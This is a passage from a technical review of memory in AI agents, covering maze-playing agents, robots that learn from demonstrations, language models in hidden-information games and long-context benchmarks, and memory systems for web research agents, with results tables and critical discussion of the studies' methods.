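The player collected rewards slowly at first and faster later in the episode, as one would expect of someone learning the map. An experiment on Dreamer, one of the agents, gave more direct evidence that memory limited performance. Dreamer learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises on its predictions. When Pasukonis and colleagues also trained it to keep track of where the objects were, its score rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11×11 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the largest. This training used information that a normal agent doesn't get, so the result helps diagnose Dreamer's weakness but isn't a fair comparison with the other agents.

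In November 2026, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte reported the best results so far on the benchmark in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They started with R2I, an agent whose world model is designed to carry information over long sequences, and kept training it during the test. At the start of each episode, the agent makes a fresh copy of its networks. After every step, it trains the copy on what it has seen in the current maze, mixed with older experience so that it doesn't lose its general skills. The maze's layout is then partly stored in the copy's weights. The benefit grows during the episode, and after 4,000 steps the agent was collecting reward 53.7% faster than R2I without the extra training. The drawback is that the agent needs a training update at every step of the test.

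The human scores in the table come from a single player, so they are only a rough comparison. Some of the agents' difficulty in these mazes may also be due to vision. Burchi and colleagues made a flat version of the mazes in which the agent sees the 3×3 squares around it from above. In the largest of these, training during the test raised R2I's score from 171.6 to 244.3 and that of a newer version of Dreamer from 46.2 to 185.0. A human player scored 201.0 and the oracle 311.4. In the smallest flat maze, where R2I was already close to the human score, the extra training made no difference.

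## Experiments with robots that learn from demonstrations

Robots often learn to handle objects by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often between 50 and a few hundred times, and a network learns to predict the person's next action from camera images and joint positions. A reinforcement learning agent can discover from its rewards that a cue was worth keeping, but an imitating robot learns only from what the demonstrator did, and the demonstrations seldom show it how to recover from its own mistakes.

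Many of these policies use very little of the past. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev et al., 2026) lists the inputs of several well-known ones: OpenVLA acts on one image, Octo on two, RT-1 on six and RoboVLMs on 16. One reason for using so few images is speed, since a robot arm needs new actions several times a second and every extra image slows the network down. In the system described in *MemER* (Sridhar, Pan et al., 2025), processing 32 frames, or about 16 seconds of history, took one second. The other reason is that robots often perform worse when they are given more history.

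### Copying the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the original work on this problem, found that "access to more information can yield worse performance". A network learns to use whatever predicts the expert's action, whether or not it caused that action. In recorded demonstrations, the expert's previous action is often an excellent predictor.

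Suppose a person drives through a town for ten minutes and stops at ten traffic lights. Ten times a second, a recorder logs whether the driver chose "go" or "stay". Only 20 of the 6,000 recorded actions differ from the one before, so a policy that repeats the previous action is right 99.7% of the time. A policy that responds to the lights but misreads one frame in a hundred is right 99% of the time, so training favours copying. On the road, however, the copying policy never moves, because it starts from a standstill and keeps repeating "stay", while the policy that responds to the lights only hesitates occasionally for a tenth of a second.

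Researchers call this the inertia problem in driving and the *copycat* problem more generally. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that policies trained on histories sometimes do worse than those trained on the latest observation alone. A policy that sees a single image has little chance to copy the previous action, because the image barely shows what the car was just doing.

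Several methods try to remove the false correlation. De Haan and colleagues let the policy act in the environment, or ask the expert questions, to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. In DAgger, a related method, the expert says what to do in the situations that the robot reaches by itself. In the example, the expert would keep answering "go" for a car standing at a green light, so copying the previous action would no longer match the expert's answers. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) trains the network to discard information about the previous action, without further contact with the expert or the environment. The 2022 paper trains a memory module to predict how the action changes, which it cannot do by copying the previous action.

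*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a persistent hazard. Each form has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. Researchers also disagree about the cause. One earlier paper argues that policies do not confuse causes, and that the robot's own errors lead it into situations unlike those in its training data.

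### Histories missing from the demonstrations

Robots with history can underuse their past actions as well as copy them too much. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well past actions predict the current one, for both learned policies and the people they imitate. Older regression policies, which output a single best estimate, were more predictable than the demonstrators. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of actions, had predictability scores 10 to 100 times lower than the demonstrators', a sign that they underused their past actions.

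The remedy that Torne and colleagues propose is to make the policy output its past actions along with its next ones, so that training penalises it for losing track of what it did. This is nearly the opposite of the 2020 method, which removed the previous action. It leaves the whole history in place and changes what the policy learns from it. The success rates below come from 100 simulated episodes for each of three training runs:

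| Task | Diffusion, two frames | Diffusion, plain history | Diffusion, past actions predicted | Regression, plain history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% | 31% |
| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% | 78% |
| Tool hang | 51% | 0% | 75% | 40% |
| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% | 51% |
| Return a block | 28% | 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Long square | 12% | 3% | 93% | 89% |

The last two tasks require memory, for example of where a block lay at the start. The old regression design solved both with plain history and no special training, so adding history does not always cause the collapse shown in the third column. On four tasks with real robots, past-action prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for a policy without history. Plain history had a success rate close to zero on three of the four. The paper does not state the number of real-robot trials.

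*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the harm to the number of possible histories. Suppose a robot searches six drawers in a fixed order and needs one, two or three tries to open each. Differences in the number of tries alone give $3^6 = 729$ possible histories. A set of 200 demonstrations can't cover them all, especially since skilled demonstrators rarely need three tries. When the robot fumbles a handle, its history no longer resembles anything in its training data.

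An experiment with a simulated keypad supports this explanation. The robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so each press depended on how many buttons it had already pressed. Mark and colleagues gave the network extra training to predict that number. Its accuracy improved on new demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the robot's own attempts, where the share of correct presses also fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to infer the count from features that were reliable only when an expert was in control.

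In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a task without images. The task resembles a T-maze learned from demonstrations. An agent must move to −1 or +1 and sees the correct goal only once, at a random moment. Policies given the full history succeeded less often as the episodes grew longer, and extra demonstrations eventually seemed to stop helping.

In a real task, however, more demonstrations did help. Mark and colleagues' robot had to swap the mug in a coffee machine for another one, which requires remembering which mug was there first. With 200 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 5% of the time using plain history. With enough of the 900 demonstrations the team collected, using plain history worked as well as the team's own method.

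### Key frames

That method keeps only a few *key frames*. Once a second, a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) answers a simple question, such as whether a drawer is open. The system stores the first frame of each event detected this way, and the policy acts on these frames and the current one. In the drawer example, all 729 histories reduce to the same six pictures.

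Key frames reduce the history, which leaves the policy fewer false correlations to learn, but they do not teach it which inputs matter for its actions. During training, the policy also never receives a key frame less than three seconds old, so it can't infer its last action by comparing two successive images.

Mark and colleagues compared four policies on a two-armed robot. The puzzle figures are the average share of the task completed:

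| Task | Current frame | Plain history | Past actions predicted | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Transfer exactly two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap the mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

The plain-history policy sometimes made the dropping motion over the marshmallow bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. The drawer comparison is not entirely fair to this policy because it received only five past frames, covering 25 seconds. The task could take up to 90 seconds, so the frames showing the first drawers may have fallen outside that window.

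The drawer and puzzle figures come from 18 trials per policy. The policy with key frames found the keys six times, and the one with plain history never did. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of key frames would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The policy without memory found the keys twice, and the same calculation for that gap gives about 11%. With key frames, only two of the 18 puzzle attempts succeeded completely, the same number as with past-action prediction.

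Sridhar and colleagues use key frames differently, with two models. A high-level model looks at the last eight frames and up to eight older key frames that it has chosen itself, and writes an instruction such as "look in left bin". A low-level policy sees only the present and carries out the instruction. In one task, the robot looked for three objects in turn among three bins, and ideally remembered what it had seen in each. In another, it added a set number of scoops of two ingredients to two bowls. In the third, it cleared two shelves, dusted them and put the objects back where they had been. The table gives totals over 20 trials per task:

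| Input to the high-level model | Objects found (of 60) | Searches without detours (of 60) | Scoops too many or too few | Shelf steps correct (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 32 | 25 | 61 | 21 |
| Last 8 frames | 38 | 31 | 26 | 51 |
| Last 32 frames | 47 | 41 | 12 | 46 |
| Last 8 frames and key frames | 59 | 57 | 1 | 77 |
| A person giving the instructions | 58 | 58 | 0 | 73 |

Here, even plain history gave better results than no history on every measure. Every row used the same low-level policy, which received no past frames, so the added frames could lead to a wrong instruction but couldn't disturb the robot's grasp.

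### Notes in words

The high-level model can also keep its memory as text. When Sridhar and colleagues replaced the key frames with a list of recent instructions, the robot found 40 objects instead of 59. The instructions recorded what the robot had looked for, but not what else it had seen in the bins. Adding the instructions to the key frames raised the number of wrong scoops from 1 to 13. The model relied too heavily on the latest instruction in its memory and followed the usual order of steps even after a failed attempt. This resembles the copycat problem, but with instructions instead of movements.

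*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in a log of past instructions and offers a way to reduce it. A demonstrator usually picks up a bowl on the first try, so "pick up bowl" appears once in the training logs. A robot that misses twice has a log with three such entries, unlike those it was trained on. The high-level model instead keeps a short note and updates it only once the bowl is in the gripper. For training, a language model wrote example notes that kept only what the robot would still need, such as "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet", which omits the bowls' colours.

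These notes worked significantly better than the raw log on tasks such as cleaning a kitchen, which required up to fifteen minutes of memory. The robot also kept a short video memory, because a note can't easily record the exact angle of a failed grasp. Removing either the notes or the video memory made the robot perform worse. Each comparison used ten attempts per task or recipe, so the progress scores are imprecise, though they are more informative than ten yes-or-no results because the tasks had many steps.

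### Memory errors and control errors

In simulation, Dashora and colleagues separated memory errors from control errors, such as remembering the right drawer but missing its handle. In one task, the robot watched another arm hide a cube in one of three drawers and then had to open that drawer. Without a long history, 71% of failures were memory errors. With plain history, half were memory errors and half were control errors. With key frames, all were control errors, and the robot sometimes froze while opening the drawer.

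The timing of the key frames was part of the difficulty. Even a policy that received perfectly timed key frames in training and testing made mistakes. Randomly shifting the key frames by a moderate amount during training improved the policy, probably because it no longer depended on events happening at exact moments.

Dashora and colleagues' own method condenses the full history into a short numerical code. During training, a vision-language model marks the parts of past and present images that matter, and the code must contain enough information to reconstruct them. The policy then acts on recent codes instead of images. Over three simulated tasks with 100 trials each and one real task with 20, the method's success rate averaged 91.5%, compared with 66.8% for their version of key frames. Both methods limit the information that reaches the policy, but the code changes smoothly over time,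 without the jumps that occur when a new key frame arrives.

### Added history without harm

Some large models use long histories without becoming clumsier. Torne and colleagues' *MEM* robot performed as well as the same model without memory on delicate tasks that don't require it. The researchers credit the robot's varied training data, which included imperfect demonstrations and internet videos. A version given video memory only in the final stage of training used it much less well. This fits Mark and colleagues' explanation, since varied data cover more of the histories a robot may produce.

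*MemoryWAM* (2026) reports that LingBot-VA, a model that keeps its full history, did well on most of nine simulated memory tasks after training on 50 demonstrations of each. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a longer history sharply reduced performance on one task but not on the others. The paper suggests that the task's sparse images may have made different situations look alike.

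### Memory benchmarks

Most of these methods did better on tasks their inventors chose than in tests by others. Past-action prediction averaged 70% success in its first real-robot tests but 25% on the three tasks for which Mark and colleagues report success rates. Sridhar and colleagues' method succeeded more than 90% of the time on their own tasks but 42% on *RoboMME*, a benchmark by Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026). The later tests used modified versions of both methods, so the change of tasks may not explain the whole drop.

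*RoboMME* has 16 simulated tasks, such as finding a hidden cube or repeating a movement from a video. Dai and colleagues built most of the policies on the same pretrained model and tested each on 50 episodes per task, usually averaging over nine runs. The model succeeded 17.9% of the time without memory and 19.7% with its past actions added as text. The best result, 44.5%, came from adding frames spaced evenly over the history, which is close to the plain history that failed elsewhere. These frames influenced the action network through a separate path. When the model instead read them together with the current image, the average was 30.7%. People scored 90.5%, but they only chose the next step, and a planner moved the arm.

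No kind of memory was best at everything. With Sridhar and colleagues' key frames, the model found a cube hidden during a button press 72% of the time, compared with 25% with evenly spaced frames. When it had to reproduce a pattern, it succeeded 17% of the time with key frames and 54% with evenly spaced frames. On a real robot, the model succeeded in 4 of 40 trials without memory, 19 with written subgoals and 25 with evenly spaced frames. Both kinds of memory clearly helped, but 40 trials are too few to rank them.

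A robot can also fail a memory task because it handles objects badly. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, which expands a 2025 benchmark from 32 tabletop tasks to 90, can be used to check for this. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a policy without history on 14 of the tasks, and it succeeded 21% of the time. Seven of the 14 required the robot to choose among equally likely objects or places. It succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts at these seven, while random choices followed by perfect movements would succeed in about 35. The robot therefore handled the objects reasonably well but showed no sign of choosing better than chance.

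*μVLA* (2026) changed only the memory of one robot model, adding a recurrent state that the model updates as it acts. According to Cherepanov and colleagues, this raised success from 42% to 84% on five tasks from the same family and from 7% to 23% on 18 tasks outside its training. In *RoboMME*, models with recurrent memory had average success rates between 18% and 22%, hardly better than without memory. Dai and colleagues suspect that the shallow recurrent layers they added to a pretrained model made training unstable.

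## Tests of language models in games that hide earlier observations

Games on a screen mostly avoid the control errors that complicate memory tests with robots, because each move is only a short command. A pretrained language model can also play them from written rules, without training on the task. In *Beyond the Current Observation*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) built two such games for models that read both images and text, and called the pair RNG-Bench (Reconstructive Non-Markov Games).

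In *Matching Pairs*, the model faces a grid of face-down cards and turns over two at a time. Matching cards disappear and others flip back, so the model has to remember where it saw each card. In *3D Maze*, it moves from a start to a goal and sees only the view straight ahead. It has to use all the views so far to work out the maze's layout, its own position and the direction it is facing.

In the standard setting, the earlier part of the game stays in the model's context. A model that can't find a card it has already turned over is therefore failing to use an image it can still read.

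Boards range from 4×4 to 12×14 cards and mazes from 5×5 to 15×15. The cards can be text or pictures, with pictures ranging from ordinary playing cards to patches of random noise. The maze can appear as symbols, flat images or a 3D scene, and a further setting limits how many past steps the model sees. The largest games take about 128,000 tokens and 350 images. Qwen3.5-397B found 90.6% of the pairs on a 4×4 board but only 0.7% on a 12×12 board, which is half a pair out of 72. A bigger board means both more cards to remember and a longer game, and these results don't separate the two effects.

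### Scores

The main results come from 10×10 boards with noise pictures and 13×13 mazes whose shortest route averages 60 steps:

| Model | Pairs found | Responses per pair found | Mazes solved | Share of maze explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 8.01 | 20% | 32.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.0% | 10.00 | 50% | 36.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 43.2% | 11.57 | 20% | 19.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 38.0% | 13.16 | 10% | 17.9% |
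| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.3% | 19.74 | 0% | 21.0% |

The models evidently had 250 responses each, or five for each of the 50 pairs on the board, and every model ran out, since multiplying the share of pairs found by the responses per pair found gives 5.0 in every row. The best possible player would clear the board in about 162 responses, or 3.24 per pair. A player with no memory, turning over cards at random, would find between one and three pairs, so even the weakest model in the table was using a good deal of what it had seen.

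The maze scores are less certain. They are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten mazes per model. In that case, Gemini-3.1-Pro would outscore GPT-5.4 by at least the observed margin about 17% of the time even if the two models were equally good.

When two models took turns on the same board, the ranking changed. Gemini-3.1-Pro won all 16 of its games, while GPT-5.4 won seven, drew two and lost seven. Ding and colleagues say that Gemini made better use of the cards its opponents turned over. But these games also used pictures of playing cards instead of noise, which may have helped some models more than others.

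All five models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and there is some evidence that newer models cope better with surroundings they can't see. The blogger qingze writes in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* that Anthropic reported Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game from screen images alone, without the maps and navigation aids that earlier runs had. But a model may know Pokémon's world from its training data, whereas RNG-Bench generates new mazes.

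### What the Memory Gap measures

To find out why models fail, Ding and colleagues run each game twice. In the normal run, the model has only its history. In the oracle run, the program also puts the hidden state into the prompt at every step. If a model scores $S$ in the normal run and $S^*$ in the oracle run, then

$$\text{Memory Gap} = \left(1 - \frac{S}{S^*}\right) \times 100\%.$$

A model that scores 40 normally and 80 with the oracle has a Memory Gap of 50%. The reported gaps are 46 to 51 points on Matching Pairs and 31 to 41 on the maze, and Ding and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors come from forgetting. On the boards in the table, GPT-5.4 found 62.3% of the pairs without help, so its gap there could be at most 37.7%, which is below the reported range for Matching Pairs.

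I don't think the conclusion follows from the gap, because the oracle does much more than restore memories. To find a matching card without it, the model has to take in a patch of noise, note where it was, and recognise the same patch many turns later. In the maze, it has to turn a series of first-person views into a floor plan. The oracle does all of this for it. The maze oracle also shows the true map, including corridors the model has never entered. Even a player with perfect eyesight and memory would have a Memory Gap, because it would do better with a map that saved it from searching for the goal.

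Other experiments by Ding and colleagues suggest that vision limits the models' scores. Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 solved Matching Pairs perfectly when the cards were text. With noise pictures, they found only 38.3% and 43.3% of the pairs, evidently on an easier board than the one in the table. Both versions require the same memory. In the notes published with their code, Ding and colleagues name vision as the bottleneck, "not history length", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's emphasis on forgetting.

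The results for GPT-5.4 are a second reason for doubt. The model's score fell from 62.3% to 15.3% when the researchers removed the written record of its moves, although the pictures in its context still showed every card it had turned over. It could make little use of the cards' positions unless they were also given as text.

None of this shows that the models remember images well. A model might see a noise patch clearly when it appears and still fail to connect it with the same patch 40 turns earlier, because it has no word for the pattern to look up. Asking it to compare two cards side by side would help distinguish this failure from a failure to see the patches clearly.

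Other studies find that some models do much worse with images than with text even when there is little or nothing to remember. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) uses mazes that are in full view. Playing step by step, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 84.4% of them from text and 46.7% from images. It read positions off the image with only 27.1% accuracy, but adding a ruler to the picture raised this to 77.9%, about the same as with text. The proprietary models in the study solved at least 96.4% of the mazes with either kind of input. *MET-Bench* (2025) asked models to predict the state of a Minecraft game by choosing among four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 88.4% of the time when it read the state as text and 41.8% when it saw a first-person image.

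The Memory Gap can also fail to detect forgetting, because a model that can't read a map doesn't benefit from having one. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), models look at handwritten digits through a series of small glimpses. When a program pasted the glimpses together into one picture, some models became more accurate, while others couldn't interpret the picture. The ten models tested also had two problems that better memory would not fix. They tended to stop looking before they had seen the whole sequence, and they often kept an early wrong belief after seeing evidence against it.

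### Training a small model on the games

Both games run in simulators that can compute the best move at every step and so supply any number of worked examples. Ding and colleagues used these examples to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that had scored zero on the test boards and solved none of the test mazes. After training on optimal play, it found 14.6% of the pairs but still solved no mazes. After training that also included 6,000 filtered examples of play by language models, it found 29.5% of the pairs and solved 10% of the mazes. The test grids were all larger than those in training.

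Some of this gain must come from learning to play at all, since the model started from nothing. Training also helped a little on other tasks. The trained model scored 5.2 points higher on a benchmark of questions about past episodes and 3.4 points higher on average on a set of memory and spatial tests. These gains suggest it learned more than the rules of the two games, though we can't tell from the experiment whether it got better at seeing or at remembering.

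### The position of the needed fact

Models can also overlook information in plain text. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration, which they called "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises their finding that models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the prompt and considerably worse when it was in between. One proposed cause is that models give extra attention to the first and last tokens regardless of their content.

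Testing whether a fact's position matters requires moving the fact and changing nothing else. *Mixing Matters* (2026) uses ten prompts for each question, all with the same nine distracting documents but with the document containing the answer in a different position. Another prompt leaves that document out to measure how often the model gets the answer without it, and one more contains only that document to check that the model can answer at all.

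Models still perform worse on information in the middle of a text, but this depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the text in tasks about words and paragraphs. When models had to fill in a missing sentence, most of them did best in the middle. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow matching of words and connectives, so the result isn't good evidence that the models understood the middle of the text. Weak performance in the middle is also not a reason for a harness to delete it, because a passage that models find hard to use may still contain the answer, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out.

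For an agent, the distance between learning a fact and needing it matters more than the fact's position in a fixed document. *CTXAgent* (2026) builds long coding sessions in which this distance is between 3 and 90 turns, and up to 200 in the longest sessions. The agent has to answer from memory, without using its tools. *CTXAgent* also records whether the harness condensed the history in the meantime, which may have removed the fact.

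### Length and competition

Hong and colleagues introduced the term "context rot" for the decline in performance they saw in 18 leading models as inputs grew longer. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that such studies change length and content together. A longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the answer, and in the paper's retrieval experiments, these similar passages caused most of the decline with length. On this view, a robot's safety rule about a laptop would be easier to miss among fifty rules about other objects than among thousands of unrelated sensor readings.

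The paper reviews theoretical work that gives one reason why extra material might do limited harm. If each of $N$ distractors gets a random relevance score, the right passage has to beat the highest of them. The margin it needs grows as $\sqrt{\log N}$, so going from a thousand distractors to a million raises it by only about 41%. Outdated versions of the same fact do much more harm. As they accumulate, accuracy at finding the latest version falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

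Recent models seem to tolerate a lot of irrelevant text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded reasoning problems with other problems, without their solutions. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but ten runs per condition could easily miss a real loss of five points. The comparison also can't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy, because both prompts were at least that long.

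Agents can fail more often on tasks with many steps for reasons other than the length of the context. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents given their natural history, a compressed version or a version padded with extra text. Success fell as the number of dependent steps rose from 2 to 32. Padding didn't make the fall any steeper, but compression did. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the natural history and by 0.69 with the compressed one. At these rates, a 90% success rate would fall after four doublings to 61% with the natural history and 36% with the compressed one. Similarly, *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that deeper coding tasks were harder even among runs with contexts of similar length.

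These results show that long tasks can fail for reasons other than a long context, but they don't isolate the effect of memory either. An agent that remembers everything but gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 32 dependent steps without an error only 72% of the time.

### AgentLongBench

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can piece together facts from the record of a long game. A program generates the games, in which a player has to identify a hidden item, which in one version is a Pokémon character. The player can use search tools to list candidates. After each wrong guess, the environment compares every attribute of the guess with the target's and shows whether each number should be higher or lower. The model then answers questions about the record, which is between 32,000 and 4 million tokens long. Some questions ask how often a value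 appeared, and the hardest ask which item fits all the clues. Unlike in RNG-Bench, the model doesn't choose the moves, so its mistakes don't affect what it sees next.

GPT-4.1 answered the hardest question correctly about 30 to 40% of the time in shorter contexts, but when Fang and colleagues replaced the Pokémon names and attributes with arbitrary codes, almost every model scored close to zero on it. They infer that the models had relied partly on what they already knew about Pokémon. A test with familiar content can therefore make a model appear to use its context when it isn't doing so.

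They also compared two formats of the same total length. In the concise format, tools return short answers over hundreds of turns. In the verbose format, they return long lists over fewer turns. For each type of question, Fang and colleagues calculated the *adequate context length*, the number of tokens a model must go through to gather the evidence for one answer. GPT-4.1's results at 128,000 tokens were as follows:

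| Format | Question about | Adequate context length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the evidence spreads out, even though the record is the same length in every row. The questions about tool output may be harder in other ways, so the spread of the evidence probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

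Total length still affected scores. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1 declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, scoring below 40 and below 30 respectively at a million tokens. Grok-4.1 stayed above 50 at 2 million. These models are from 2025, so the scores are already dated.

Four memory systems, including Mem0, mostly did worse with Qwen3-30B as the underlying model than Qwen3-30B did by itself. Mem0 had helped GPT-4o-mini act on user preferences, but there the model needed only one stored fact at a time. In these puzzles, every clue may rule something out, so if a search misses one, the model may not be able to find the answer.

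### When a longer history changes behaviour for the worse

A model can also give old information too much weight. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of a language model play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal is better in a single round but cooperation is better over many. Each player was shown everyone's decisions from the last 0 to 80 rounds and told that another round was very likely. A game could last up to 500 rounds.

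Seven models and four games gave 28 combinations. In ten of them, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length, apart from the condition with no history. Liu and colleagues classify the other 18 as "memory cursed". The table gives cooperation rates for five of the combinations:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% |
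| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods Game | 0.0% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 36.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The models usually needed some history to cooperate, but two rounds of it often worked better than 80. The label "cursed" covers very different cases, though, including Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, where it lost only three points with a longer history.

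To test whether prompt length had caused the drop in cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds and changed its contents. In the Trust Game, they replaced the oldest 78 rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation and kept the last two. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but the recovery was smaller when they kept more of the real rounds. A long prompt alone therefore does not stop these models from cooperating.

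The control doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the invented rounds also give the model a long run of cooperation to imitate. Filling the same space with neutral text would separate the two influences. But another experiment supports the idea that the older rounds matter. When a player who saw two rounds and one who saw 80 played in the same game, the player with the longer history cooperated less. For Llama-4-Scout, the difference was 28 percentage points.

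Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds of history in one game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that listing past betrayals makes retaliation easier to justify. They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds, which raised its cooperation at 80 rounds by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, including in games it hadn't trained on. Since 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

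### Information that is present but unused

Some failures with the full history in view have causes other than poor attention, and better recall would not necessarily fix them. In Matching Pairs, some models used the old observations perfectly once they were in text, so much of their trouble came from the form of the information. Showing them the same noise pictures again would not necessarily have helped. The long-memory players in the Trust Game used the old rounds but drew the wrong lesson from them, so they needed a different remedy.

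Neither explanation accounts for the user preferences that models could recall but didn't act on, which were short, legible sentences. The requests in that study didn't mention the preferences, whereas most of the tests in this section indicate what to look for. In Matching Pairs, the card a model turns over shows which card to find elsewhere, and a question about a long document specifies what to search for. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model will remember an old constraint, such as the robot arm's rule about the laptop, when it applies.

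## Web research agents compared under windows, summaries and recall

A web research agent searches and reads web pages for tens or hundreds of steps before it answers a question. The usual test is BrowseComp, whose questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for the historian related to a famous author who was one of ten siblings and named a poem after a baby animal. An agent might read about a writer's siblings at step 10 and need that fact only at step 60, when it finds a poem by the same writer.

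To compare ways of handling old history, researchers keep the model, the questions and the tools the same and change only what happens to the earlier steps. The main options are:

| Option | What the model still sees of its older steps |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | All of them, until the context window is full |
| Drop old tool outputs | Its own reasoning and actions, without the older search results and pages |
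| Keep the last $k$ steps | Nothing from before those steps |
| Rolling summary | A text that replaces them |
| Recall | Short notes, plus any stored parts that the agent asks for |

### State-Adaptive Memory

Hu and colleagues tested all five. Their recall system, State-Adaptive Memory (SAM), adds a second, smaller model that manages the history while the main model does the research. When the context reaches 64,000 tokens, SAM groups the earlier steps into *pages* of up to 32,000 tokens. For each page, the memory model writes a short *cue* that records what the agent has established, what it has ruled out and what is still open. SAM keeps the cue in the context and moves the raw page to a store outside it.

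To recover a detail, the agent calls a memory tool with a list of pages and a goal, such as finding everything it has read about a certain writer. It picks the pages by reading the cues, without similarity search. The memory model reads the chosen pages one at a time and adds whatever is relevant to the goal to an extract. The agent receives only this extract, so its context consists of the question, the recent steps, all the cues and the recalled text.

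The raw pages remain available, so the index-problem bound on summaries written in advance limits only the cues. A cue doesn't have to contain the needed detail, but it must give the agent enough information to guess which page does. The agent also has to decide to look, which is why some systems send reminders unprompted. *ACM* (2026) describes a similar tool for querying the original messages behind a summary, and prompts the agent to use it when an old summary looks relevant to a new line of search.

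Hu and colleagues trained the memory model, Qwen3.5-9B, in two stages. In the first stage, Claude-4.5-Opus and GPT-5.4 did the memory model's job on a set of research questions. Qwen3.5-9B then learned to imitate the cues and extracts they had produced in runs that ended in a correct answer.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. A recall may affect an answer dozens of steps later, which creates the same credit assignment problem as in the Active T-Maze. To address this, SAM's training branches at each memory call. The memory model writes three alternative outputs, and the main model continues separately from each. Branching goes up to three levels deep, which gives as many as 27 endings per question. An output's outcome score is the share of correct endings among those that follow from it. Since the three alternatives start from the same context, differences in their scores reflect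 the outputs themselves, apart from chance.

The outcome score makes up only 30% of the reward. The other 70% is a rating from GPT-5.4, which compares the output with what three large models produced from the same pages and goal. Suppose one extract leads to correct answers in six of nine endings and gets a rating of 6 out of 10, while another leads to three correct answers and gets an 8. Their rewards are

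$$0.3 \times \tfrac{6}{9} + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times \tfrac{3}{9} + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66,$$

so training favours the extract that led to half as many correct answers. Much of this stage therefore still teaches the small model to write like larger ones.

### SAM's scores

All the methods had a 128,000-token window, and every method that shortened the history did so at 64,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues ran each question three times and averaged the results. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of difficult academic questions:

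| Treatment of old history | GLM-4.7: BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 43.5 | 52.5 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 34.0 |
| Drop old tool outputs | 49.0 | 62.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 43.5 | 36.0 |
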